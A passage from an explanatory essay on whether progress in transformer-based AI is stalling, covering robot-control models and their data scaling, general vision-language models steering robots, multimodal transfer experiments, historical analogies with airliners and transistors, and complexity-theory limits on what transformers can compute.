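The UniWAM team reports a log-linear scaling law with this mixture, meaning that each doubling of the data brings the same improvement. If each doubling added 5 percentage points to the success rate, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings would add 5 points, but adding 20 points would take a total of 160,000 hours. Robots would then have the same steeply diminishing returns as language models, except that someone has to record most of the robot data for the purpose.

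Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes him as saying that once a model can recombine what it has learned, its capabilities grow more than linearly with the data. Both claims could be true, because they may concern different quantities. A robot that can combine any of 10 movements with any of 10 objects can do 100 tasks, and one that knows 20 of each can do 400. Doubling the data could then quadruple the number of tasks while success on any one task rises slowly. The laundry experiment with π0.7 does not test Levine's claim, since it used four amounts of data and a single kind of task.

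Companies are also looking for cheaper data. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a 2026 model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, first learns about physical tasks in general from recordings that people make with hand-held devices, without a robot. It then adapts to a particular robot using remote-control demonstrations. Dyna-2, from Dyna Robotics, is a world-action model, so it can draw on what a video generator has already learned.

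### General models that steer robots directly

Until recently, a model needed robot data to control a robot well. In September 2026, a team mainly at Tsinghua University showed that a general model could do without training on it. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, built RoboDawn, an interface through which a vision-language model (VLM) steers a robot by writing simple commands. It works in a loop:

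1. The software shows the model camera images with a grid drawn over them, the position of the gripper, the outcome of the previous commands and the model's own notes.
2. The model reasons about what to do and writes a few commands, such as lowering the left gripper by 5 cm and closing it. A single command can move the gripper up to 20 cm or turn it up to 90°.
3. Ordinary motion-planning software turns each command into a complete movement and carries it out.
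4. The software takes new images, and the loop starts again.

Guo and colleagues tested RoboDawn on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, RoboDawn succeeded 53.2% of the time. Adding one worked example of the task to the prompt raised this to 73.6%. π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, scored 46.0% after training on 50 demonstrations of every task.

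The protocol favours a general model in one respect, because the robot-trained models learned in tidy scenes and were then tested in randomly altered ones. That is hard for a model trained on little else, and Fast-WAM scored only 1.9%. The lead without an example is also modest. GPT-6 Astra made 500 attempts, ten at each task, so its score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The lead with an example is much larger, but the comparison does not include π0.7, which is two versions newer than π0.5.

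A further experiment bears directly on whether progress in general models carries over to robots. Guo and colleagues kept the interface and the single example and changed only the model:

| General model | Success on RoboTwin 2.0 with one example |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.6% |

The strongest model was therefore five times as good at robot control as the weakest, though the researchers gave neither any robot training. We cannot tell how much of that difference came from architecture, because OpenAI and Google have not published these models' designs. Reasoning certainly mattered, since Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate without an example fell from 47.0% to 34.8% when Guo and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it acted.

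### Why the scores differ so much

A month later, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, published a broader study of GPT-6 Astra, with more than 2,000 trials and an interface of their own. Some of their results look far better than others:

| Test | Interface | No example in the prompt | With an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboDawn | 53.2% | 73.6% |
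| RoboTwin 2.0 | Zhou and colleagues' | – | 76.0% |
| RoboDojo, 42 varied simulated tasks | RoboDawn | 35.67% | 47.17% |
| RoboDojo | Zhou and colleagues' | – | 26.92% |
| Precise geometric tasks, simulated | Zhou and colleagues' | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| Five tasks on a real robot | Zhou and colleagues' | 40% | 80% |

GPT-6 Astra had a demonstration in its prompt when it scored 76.0% but not when it scored 11.1%, so the two results are not comparable. The demonstration accounts for much of the difference. With one in the prompt, the two teams get nearly the same result on RoboTwin 2.0.

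They disagree on RoboDojo, and the interface is a likely reason. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the model specifies a shift and a rotation of the gripper, and the controller makes this movement in steps of at most 1 cm. Each call normally allows ten steps, so a 20 cm movement takes at least two calls, whereas RoboDawn can make it with one command. Guo and colleagues also list another team's result for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, which was 22.58% without an example. RoboDawn scored 34–36%, depending on which tasks are counted. If the other conditions were similar, the better interface raised the same model's score by more than 11 percentage points.

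Allowing more commands also helps. With one example, RoboDawn's success rate on RoboDojo rose from 31.2% to 47.2% when Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 60 to 240 commands, because the model could detect failures and try again.

How the software presents information can have an even larger effect. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra five tasks that depend on touch, such as inserting a plug. It succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when the software replaced the sensor images with the measured forces written as text. The model could evidently reason about contact but had trouble interpreting the unfamiliar images.

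The rest of the difference comes from what the tasks require. In many RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, the robot picks something up and puts it somewhere. The geometric tasks, such as steering a long bar through a narrow gap or standing a book upright in a slot, were designed to be easy to understand but hard to carry out. Without an example, GPT-6 Astra completed four of the 36 geometric scenes, and it completed none in seven of the nine kinds of task.

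Robots with fingers were similarly hard to control. On 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid with jointed hands, GPT-6 Astra scored 18.96% even when given examples, while π0.5 scored 37.0% and the best robot-trained model scored 60.5%. Text and photographs probably contain little information about how to coordinate ten fingers. Demonstrations from the same robot supply that information, and training on them is still the better method for tasks that depend most on dexterity.

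### What limits deployment

Even the better scores in simulation are far below what useful work would require. Robot-trained models also struggle, as general models do. In Guo and colleagues' RoboDojo comparison, the best robot-trained model, DM0.5, scored 19.34% in simulation, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 13.93% and π0.5 scored 6.91%.

Precision is one obstacle. Zhou and colleagues found that, across their five simulated test sets, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of trials that depended on understanding the task and 36% of those that depended on precision. This gap overstates the contrast, because nearly half of the precision trials involved the humanoid with jointed hands. But precision tasks had lower scores in all four test sets that contained both kinds of task. On RoboTwin 2.0, for example, the scores were 92% for understanding and 78% for precision.

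In real-robot trials, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in all five attempts. Without an example, it inserted a block into a close-fitting cup in only two of five attempts and never picked up a mango that was longer than the gripper could open. It needed to turn the gripper and grasp the mango across its short side while avoiding a nearby peach, and with one example it succeeded in three of five attempts. In separate tests of RoboDawn, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash on real robots, the model put a block in a basket in nine of ten attempts but never folded a cloth in ten attempts. π0.7's 80% success rate at folding T-shirts suggests that robot training still adds a lot, though the robot and garment were different.

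Speed is a greater problem for general models than for robot-trained ones. Guo and colleagues measured how long several systems compute for each stretch of movement:

| System | Type | Computing time | Movement produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | vision-language-action | 0.1 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Fast-WAM | world-action | 0.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| LingBot-VA | world-action | 8.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
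| RoboDawn with Seed-2.1-Pro | general model | 9.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

π0.5 can compute its next movements while the robot is still carrying out the last ones. A robot under RoboDawn stands still most of the time, which is acceptable for tidying a table but not for catching a falling glass. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 28 minutes for a RoboDojo task, more than ten times as long as a family of robot-trained models, and it often used about a million tokens per task. Faster chips and smaller models will shorten these times, but each decision still requires the model to read new images and reason about them.

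Mistakes also do more harm in the physical world. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem 16 times and submit the most common answer, but a robot that knocks over a vase cannot undo the damage. RoboDawn's gains from extra commands depend on recovering from failed attempts, which do no damage in a simulator. On a real robot, GPT-6 Astra knocked over a shelf while rearranging the fruit and vegetables on it. In another trial, it turned the robot's wrist to the limit of its range and could no longer complete the task. Zhou and colleagues' controller rejects movements that the joints cannot make, but it does not check whether the arm will hit something.

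Reliability is even harder to achieve on long jobs. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time, unless it can detect and correct its errors. Even π0.7's best results would not be enough for a robot that has to do all of a household's chores unsupervised.

Karcini and colleagues consider data the central bottleneck. DROID, one of the best-known public collections, holds about 76,000 demonstrations totaling 350 hours, and Open X-Embodiment pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Both are tiny compared with the text and video on the internet. Robot data are also harder to reuse than text, because each command is specific to a particular robot's body. Collecting them takes time and can damage equipment. Karcini and colleagues propose software that would turn ordinary video of people at work into movements,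 goals and measures of success that a robot can learn from. They write that another architecture alone will not supply such data.

A sceptic of the transformer could argue that a design that needs thousands of hours of recordings may itself be at fault, since people can learn to use an air fryer from a short explanation. A better design might make the shortage of data much less important. GPT-6 Astra gained 20 percentage points from a single example, which is some evidence against this because it shows that a model can learn part of a new physical task very quickly. But it did so only after training on far more text and images than any person could see in a lifetime.

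## Does carrying one design into new fields count as continued progress?

A robot that can fold a T-shirt is an advance for anyone who has laundry to do, whatever kind of network controls it. Few people on either side of the stagnation debate would deny that. They disagree about what the transformer's move from translation into images, video and robotics implies for the years ahead. There are at least three ways to read it:

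| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New abilities are progress, whatever design produces them | Progress continues as long as models learn to do new things |
| Engineers are using up one invention, field by field | Each field gains once from the switch, and progress fades when no fields are left |
| A shared design lets data and methods from one field improve the others | A network trained on several fields beats separate networks, and gains grow as more fields join |

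If every new ability counts as progress, then carrying one design into new fields counts too. But this is mostly a decision about how to use the word "progress", and it is of little use to forecasters, who need to know how many new abilities to expect. Evidence can support or weaken the other two readings.

Suppose ten fields adopt the transformer, one each year, and adoption doubles a field's performance once. Average performance rises from 1.0 to 1.5 in five years and to 2.0 in ten, then stops. Now suppose each field also improves by 10% a year after adopting the design. The average is 1.7 after five years, close to the first case, but 8.3 after twenty and still rising. Early on, we can therefore learn little from counting the fields that have adopted the transformer, and it matters more whether those fields keep improving afterward.

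So far, the fields that adopted the design have kept improving. Language models have used it for nine years and were still advancing quickly in late 2026. Google's video model Veo got much better at several visual tasks between two versions about half a year apart. A defender of the "one invention" reading could argue that these gains came from more compute and data, and will end when companies can no longer afford more. If so, progress would stop because money ran out rather than because there were no new fields to enter.

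### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

Researchers can test whether fields help one another by training one network on several of them. In *A Generalist Agent*, an early and ambitious attempt from DeepMind, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks. With the same weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist that had supplied its training data.

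Gato's generality made it weaker at Atari games. It matched or beat the average person at 23 of them. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, it beat the average person at 44. They think a larger Gato could narrow the gap, but they kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

To look for transfer, they held back four tasks, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different data, and then trained each version on a limited number of demonstrations of a held-back task:

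| Held-back task | After pretraining on everything | After pretraining on images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole (no camera) | best result | no benefit |
| Assemble parts with a simulated arm (no camera) | best result, by a smaller margin | worse than no pretraining |
| Collect apples in a 3D world | good, but no better than with related tasks alone | some benefit |
| Atari boxing | worse than no pretraining | worse than no pretraining |

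Reed and colleagues suggest that captioned photographs helped with the apple task because its simulated scenes look fairly natural, whereas the boxing game looks like nothing else in the data. Similarity between the training data and the new task seems to have mattered more than the shared design.

In a robot experiment, after 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network without pretraining succeeded in 0.5%. But Gato's pretraining had already included more than 15,000 recordings of a real robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. Most of the benefit could have come from those recordings, and little from the captions or games.

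### When two kinds of data help each other

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, defined help and harm more exactly. Two kinds of data compete if one network trained on both does worse than two networks of the same size, each trained on one kind with the same number of its tokens. If the joint network does better, there is synergy. Based on more than 250 training runs with seven kinds of data, they fitted the joint loss with

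L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the separate networks, and C is the most that training on both kinds of data together can lower the loss. The last two terms are the interference, which shrinks as the number of weights N and tokens D grows. Suppose the separate losses average 3.00 and C is 0.10. Interference of 0.25 in a small network would make the joint loss 3.15, which is worse than training separately, while interference of 0.04 in a large network would make it 2.94, which is better.

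The curves came from networks with up to 6.7 billion weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues used them to predict that competition between speech and text would end at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate networks. This is good evidence that joint training can begin to help at a larger scale. However, speech is an easy case because it contains the same words as text, and they didn't test the prediction on images.

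In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch on images and text. Loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C here is training compute, compared with C^−0.048 for the text-only GPT-3. Ten times the compute cuts either loss by about 11%. It made little difference whether the image patches went straight into the shared transformer or through a separate image network first. The main comparisons show that one transformer can learn both images and text, but they can't show whether learning one helps with the other because they include no model trained on text or images alone.

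Starting from a trained language model gave Shukor and colleagues' networks a head start. A network trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed text and image data to catch up on image captions, but up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents with pictures.

### What the 2026 experiments added

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) included the missing baseline, a network trained only on 520 billion tokens of text. It compared this baseline with networks trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. The network with added video predicted ordinary web text as well as the baseline, or slightly better. The one with added image captions did slightly worse, probably because captions are unlike other writing. Relative to the baseline, all the mixed networks did somewhat worse on less familiar text than on web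 text.

Doubling the training tokens brought almost no gain on text, which should disappoint anyone who hopes that video will revive progress in language models. Visual abilities benefited more, and the network answered questions about images best when trained on the most varied mixture of data. It also learned to predict what a moving camera would show next, mainly from general data such as video rather than from recordings made for that purpose.

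*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from another group at Meta, measured the effects in each direction by holding one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and adding up to 200 billion tokens of another. Adding text improved every visual ability tested, including generating images without a written prompt. Practice at describing images also improved image generation but slightly worsened language, while practice at generating images had little effect on describing them or on language. The experiment doesn't show that text was the best use of the extra compute, because 200 billion more image tokens might have helped the visual abilities even more.

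Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more harm in 268 runs with text, images and sound. In their formula, D tokens of one kind are worth only

D × e^(vh)

tokens when another kind makes up a share h of the mixture. The coefficient v is negative if the other kind interferes. For the effect of images on text it is −0.558. If a developer trains on a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, h is 1/11, so the text is worth e^(−0.051), or 95%, of its nominal amount. The images in effect cancel about 50 billion text tokens.

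Different kinds of data also share the network's weights, which leaves less capacity for each. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate from their fit that when text makes up a tenth of the mixture, the network learns it as if it had 66% of its weights. The figure is 47% for images and 19% for sound.

| Added data | Ability affected | *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Khandelwal and colleagues |
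|---|---|---|---|
| Text | describing images | helps | helps |
| Text | generating images | helps | hurts |
| Images | language | slight harm or no effect | hurts |
| Images | sound | – | hurts most |
| Sound | language and images | – | no clear effect |

The two teams disagree about whether text helps a network generate images, probably because they shared different amounts of the network between the two types of data. The Meta researchers gave text and images separate feed-forward networks but shared the attention layers, which they found reduced competition between them. Khandelwal and colleagues used a mixture of experts, and their experts did not divide the work by type of data. Tong and colleagues also got better results on both text and images with separate feed-forward networks. So one architecture can serve several fields, but it seems to work best when each field has some weights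 of its own.

Across these experiments, language data help other abilities more than the other data help language. Robotics shows the same pattern: RT-2 drew on knowledge from the web, and stronger general models were better at controlling robots directly. A shared design therefore speeds up progress in newer fields such as robotics. But if progress in reasoning and writing stalled, more video or robot data would probably not restart it, judging by networks of this size. This may not hold for the leading models, which are much larger, because the curves fitted by Aghajanyan and colleagues and by Khandelwal and colleagues imply that interference shrinks as networks grow.

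Joint training is also a narrow test, because methods can move between fields without shared data. π0.7 plans movements with a modified form of diffusion, which came from image generation, and mixture of experts spread from language models to models of images and sound. Neither transfer required one network to learn the old and new fields together.

### Selection, money and chips

Counting only the fields where the transformer won overstates its record. Convolutional networks matched it at image recognition once researchers gave them similar training. GraphCast (2023), Google DeepMind's weather model, used a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh around the globe. Its successor, GenCast, used attention, but only between nearby points. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, added operations that keep the estimated distances within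 each group of three amino acids consistent. For tables of data, such as customer records, methods based on decision trees beat neural networks for years, until a transformer called TabPFN overtook them on small tables.

Investment also distorts the record. Once a design leads, companies hire engineers who know it and write software for it. Its rivals fall further behind, partly because few people work on them. This imbalance may have skewed the comparison between the LSTM and the transformer.

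*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named a related problem, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer is a plausible example, because it keeps graphics chips much busier in training than the LSTM did.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a rival design needs half as many operations as a transformer but uses only 20% of a chip's capacity, while the transformer uses 60%. Training the rival takes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 units of time, and training the transformer takes 1/0.6 = 1.67, so the rival takes 50% longer despite needing fewer operations. Chip makers then design their next products for the transformer because customers run it, and the gap widens. Hooker warned that such specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try other designs.

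This weakens the argument that the transformer spread because it is the best design. It also gives the stagnation argument some support, because the field could be stuck with an inferior design. But a forecaster cares about what a dollar of computing buys, and fitting the available chips is an advantage on that measure. Researchers can also adapt a rival design to the chips, as they did when they brought recurrence back as linear attention.

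### Dominant designs

Other industries have settled on one design and kept it for decades. William Abernathy and James Utterback described the usual sequence in 1978, and Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* gives examples. At first, small firms sell very different products and nobody is sure what customers want. Then one version, the dominant design, becomes standard. Competition shifts to price, and engineers put more of their effort into manufacturing. Murmann and Frenken (2006) call this shift one of the central notions in writing on the subject.

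Progress can be considerable after a design has settled. The DC-3 of 1936 combined earlier inventions into the first large, fast airliner that was also economical over long distances. Utterback counts no major innovation in airliners between it and the jets of the 1950s, yet small refinements cut the operating cost per passenger-mile by another 50%. The light bulb had its tungsten filament and vacuum by 1909. By 1955, a 60-watt bulb cost $0.20 instead of $1.60 and gave 2.75 times as much light. The price of a given amount of light had fallen 22-fold, or about 7% a year, before adjusting for inflation.

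AI since 2017 looks similar in some ways. Developers have put much of their effort into improving data and training methods and reducing the computation that attention needs, which is roughly like improving how a factory makes a settled product. The parallel is loose, however, because better data and training also make the model itself more capable, for example at mathematics, whereas changes to a factory could not give a 1955 light bulb abilities of that kind.

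There is also historical evidence on the other side. Anderson and Tushman, in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), traced the cement and glass industries over about 90 years and minicomputers over 24. Most of the technical progress came in "eras of ferment", the periods of competing designs between a breakthrough and the emergence of a standard, but sales always peaked after the standard emerged. If AI follows that pattern, the transformer's spread into new fields is like the rise in sales, and could continue long after the fastest technical progress has ended.

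The efficiency experiments on language models partly fit this pattern. Most of the measured gain came from the transformer, but much of it arrived years after its invention, as compute grew, so the fastest improvement didn't end when the design became standard. Three industries are also a small sample, and none of them sold a product that became more capable simply because the manufacturer spent more on making it.

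### The transistor and the airliner

The silicon MOS transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls the current between two others. Engineers at Bell Labs built the first around 1960. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 contained 2,300 transistors, and NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022 contains 80 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. About six of the doublings came from making the chips larger, and the other 19 came from packing the transistors more densely.

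The design changed along the way, much as the transformer has. In the early 2010s, for example, manufacturers began to replace the flat channel that carries the current with an upright fin. Not every measure kept improving. Processors went from less than a million cycles a second in 1971 to almost four billion by the mid-2000s, but their top speeds have not doubled since.

Jet airliners stopped getting faster much earlier. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and passengers today fly no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but never replaced ordinary jets. Fuel use continued to fall, though very unevenly. *Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft, 1960 to 2008*, a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, gives the yearly improvement for new aircraft:

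| Period | Yearly improvement in fuel burned per seat-kilometre |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.3% |
| 1970s | 0.6% |
| 1980s | 3.5% |
| 1990s | 0.7% |
| 2000–2008 | 0.0% |

Compounded, these rates cut fuel use per seat roughly in half. ICCT's *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (2020) reports that progress picked up again in the 2010s with models such as the Airbus A350 and Boeing 787. Hameed and Rutherford's 2025 update, also titled *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, finds that the fuel new jets burn to carry a tonne of load one kilometre fell 43% from 1970 to 2024, or about 1% a year, but hardly at all after 2020.

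Aircraft kept the same basic layout, a tube with wings and jet engines, through both fast and slow decades of progress, so the layout cannot explain the difference. According to Hameed and Rutherford, each new generation of aircraft has burned about 15% less fuel than the last, but manufacturers have lately preferred to fit new engines to old models. In a press release on the study, the ICCT blames the plateau mainly on the fall in new aircraft types, from a peak of six a year in the late 1990s to fewer than one a year after 2020. The comparable risk for AI is that companies stop paying for large new training runs, which could happen with any architecture.

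Like the transformer, the transistor improved along a fairly predictable curve as companies spent more, and it spread into products its inventors had not built. This spread helped sustain progress, because sales of computers, phones and cameras paid for the next generation of factories. Revenue from video and robots could fund larger AI models in the same way, even if the video and robot data don't improve language ability.

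But shrinking transistors made them cheaper and, for decades, faster and more power-efficient, while enlarging transformers makes them more expensive to train. Transformers have benefited from cheap scaling mostly through the chips they run on. The returns from scaling transformers themselves diminish much faster than those from shrinking transistors did.

The airliner is the better comparison for people who think today's models lack some ability, such as learning from little experience. On their view, AI could keep getting cheaper and more reliable for decades without gaining that ability, just as jets became more economical but no faster. So far AI overall has not followed this pattern, because the best performance has kept rising while the cost of a given level of performance has fallen. Engineers also had a clearer explanation for why airliners stayed below the speed of sound: drag rises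 steeply near it, and few passengers would pay for the extra fuel. To show that the transformer faces a similar barrier, a sceptic would need to identify something it cannot learn or compute and explain why more training would not help.

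## Are there things a transformer cannot learn or compute?

The best-supported candidate for such a limit comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and other resources a problem requires. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of rounds of computation for each token it writes, whether its input is a sentence or a book. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can therefore solve only a restricted class of problems, called TC⁰. These are problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, using many gates in parallel. Each gate only checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

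The proof covers transformers whose internal numbers gain precision in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Real models use a fixed precision, so they are, if anything, more limited than the transformers in the proof.

### Tracking a series of swaps

It is harder to show that a particular problem lies outside TC⁰. The usual example is keeping track of five objects as they change places:

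| Event | Positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

Ball E ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in position 1, so a model can't just count how often each swap occurs. A light switch is easier to track, because only the number of flips matters, and a TC⁰ circuit can compute whether that number is odd or even.

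With five or more balls, tracking swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that includes TC⁰ and lets the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. The claim that a transformer cannot track five balls in one pass depends on this conjecture, although the restriction to TC⁰ itself has been proved. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same difficulty arises in following a chess game from a list of starting and target squares, and in evaluating computer code.

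Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out success only on series above some length, and that length could be enormous. A computer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so a model with dozens of layers might handle very long series in one pass if training found the right weights.

Real models fail on much shorter problems. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on series of rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, the model got only 3 of 100 right when the series contained two rearrangements, and it usually repeated the last one as its answer. The theorem cannot explain a failure on such a short series. The model had apparently not learned to combine the two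 steps.

Many everyday tracking problems are easier than this. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can look back over its whole input, so it can often retrieve the answer instead of tracking every change. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, the model only has to find the last line that sets x.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its reasoning, it got 96 of the 100 two-step series right, and it made no mistakes on series of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. Once the model has written down the current arrangement, the next pass only has to apply one more change to it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds, based on the number of steps a model may write for an input of n tokens:

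| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | at most slightly more |
| About n | tracking of anything with a finite number of states, including the five balls |
| n², n³ or any other fixed power of n | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

The theorem therefore does not limit a transformer that can reason for as long as it needs, but the reasoning can be very long. To decide whether a network of one-way roads contains a route between two places, the construction uses a number of steps that grows with the square of the description's length. A description of 10,000 tokens could require on the order of 100 million tokens of reasoning. The results also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

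*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that extra reasoning steps never stop helping. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.1 steps but not in about n, where n is the length of the input. A fixed ratio of reasoning to input, such as ten reasoning tokens for each input token, therefore rules out some problems that a longer chain of reasoning could solve.

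Lee measured how many reasoning tokens models use in practice, on documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, so its token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest documents. Of the other seven models tested, three solved some of them and four solved none.

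All seven models that Lee tested both ways solved every 1,000-swap document when they only had to list the swaps and an ordinary program applied them in order. Using the program also cut Sonnet 5.5's median time from 136 to 10 seconds and its average cost from $0.33 to $0.15. Lee works for a company and was testing his own method, on only five documents of each length. A simple text-matching program also solved them all without a language model. Still, a model's failure to track swaps in one pass matters little to a user if the model can call a program.

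### Do rival designs avoid the limit?

Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models such as Mamba support this idea. Although they carry a state from token to token, Merrill and colleagues proved that they too are confined to TC⁰. An older, simple recurrent network can track the five balls with a single layer, but it has to read the text in order, which slows training.

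More recent designs avoid the limit with a small change to linear attention. They let β, the share of the error that the delta rule corrects, be as high as 2 instead of 1, so a layer can swap two entries in its table. Suppose the table holds the numbers 3 and 8, the key is (0.71, −0.71) and the new value is 0. With β = 1, both entries become 5.5 and the information about which was larger is lost. With β = 2, they become 8 and 3. Training software can still process whole stretches of text in parallel with this change.

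*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested whether this helps in practice. The researchers trained transformers and Gated DeltaNets, which use the delta rule, with 275 million weights each. The training problems had 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables, and the test problems had up to 64,000:

| Update | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
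| Set once | x = 4 | failed on much longer problems | solved all lengths |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | failed on much longer problems | solved all lengths |
| Change by its own value | x = x + 5 | failed on much longer problems | solved all lengths |
| Swap | x and y trade values | not fully learned at any length | learned; with β up to 2, held up to about ten times the training length |

This is good evidence that the architecture matters for a specific ability. Hybrids that combined the two kinds of layer did about as well as pure Gated DeltaNets. But the advantage on swaps disappeared when the researchers tested models that had been through ordinary pretraining. Neither Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, nor a hybrid version trained on the same text did better than guessing at any length. Apparently, models don't learn the solution from ordinary text, even when their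 architecture can represent it.

Larger models have the same difficulty with longer inputs. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two kinds of update, but their accuracy on the other two fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 had no trouble with Lee's 1,000 swaps, so the number of updates or the format probably matters. If each update took as many reasoning tokens as Sonnet 5.5 used per room swap, 64,000 updates would take about 1.8 million tokens.

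### What cheaper designs must give up

One result favours the transformer. Finding the two most similar documents among 1,000 by comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, and the time required grows with the square of the number of documents. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved that if a well-known conjecture holds, no method can always find the pair substantially faster on large inputs. They also proved that a single attention operation, with small feed-forward networks before and after it, can determine whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold.

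The conjecture, called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns puzzles that require setting n on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that no method is much faster when each condition can involve many switches. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and it was unproved when Alman and Yu wrote their paper.

If it is true, a network built entirely from Mamba or linear-attention layers must fail on some large document-matching tasks in a single pass. It could compensate by writing more tokens, but the total time would again grow with the square of the input length. This limit does not apply to hybrids such as Kimi K3, because some of their layers still compare every pair of tokens. The result also applies to designs that nobody has invented yet, so a future architecture cannot match everything attention does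 with much less computation. Such an architecture might still do better on most work, since the proof concerns the hardest inputs and few tasks require comparing every part of the input with every other part.

The theorem also does not show that attention is the best possible use of quadratic time. Alman and Yu mention a problem called Match3, which a textbook method solves in quadratic time but a one-layer transformer cannot solve unless it is very large.

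Dubach's blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* concludes from such results that the transformer has a ceiling and "the ceiling is proved", which goes too far. The limit on tracking depends on an unproved conjecture and applies only to a single pass, and the document-matching result is a limit on alternatives that use less compute, not on the transformer itself.

### What the critics predict

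The best-known critics mostly rely on other arguments. Marcus writes that he argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the field needed new architectures. He says events have proved him right. His prediction about scaling has not failed, but it has not been tested cleanly either, because developers have added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools since 2024. Even if one of their systems reached AGI, he could say that scale alone had not done it. His claim that the field needs new architectures has held up less well so far. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's fivefold gain in mathematics came from further training of the same network.

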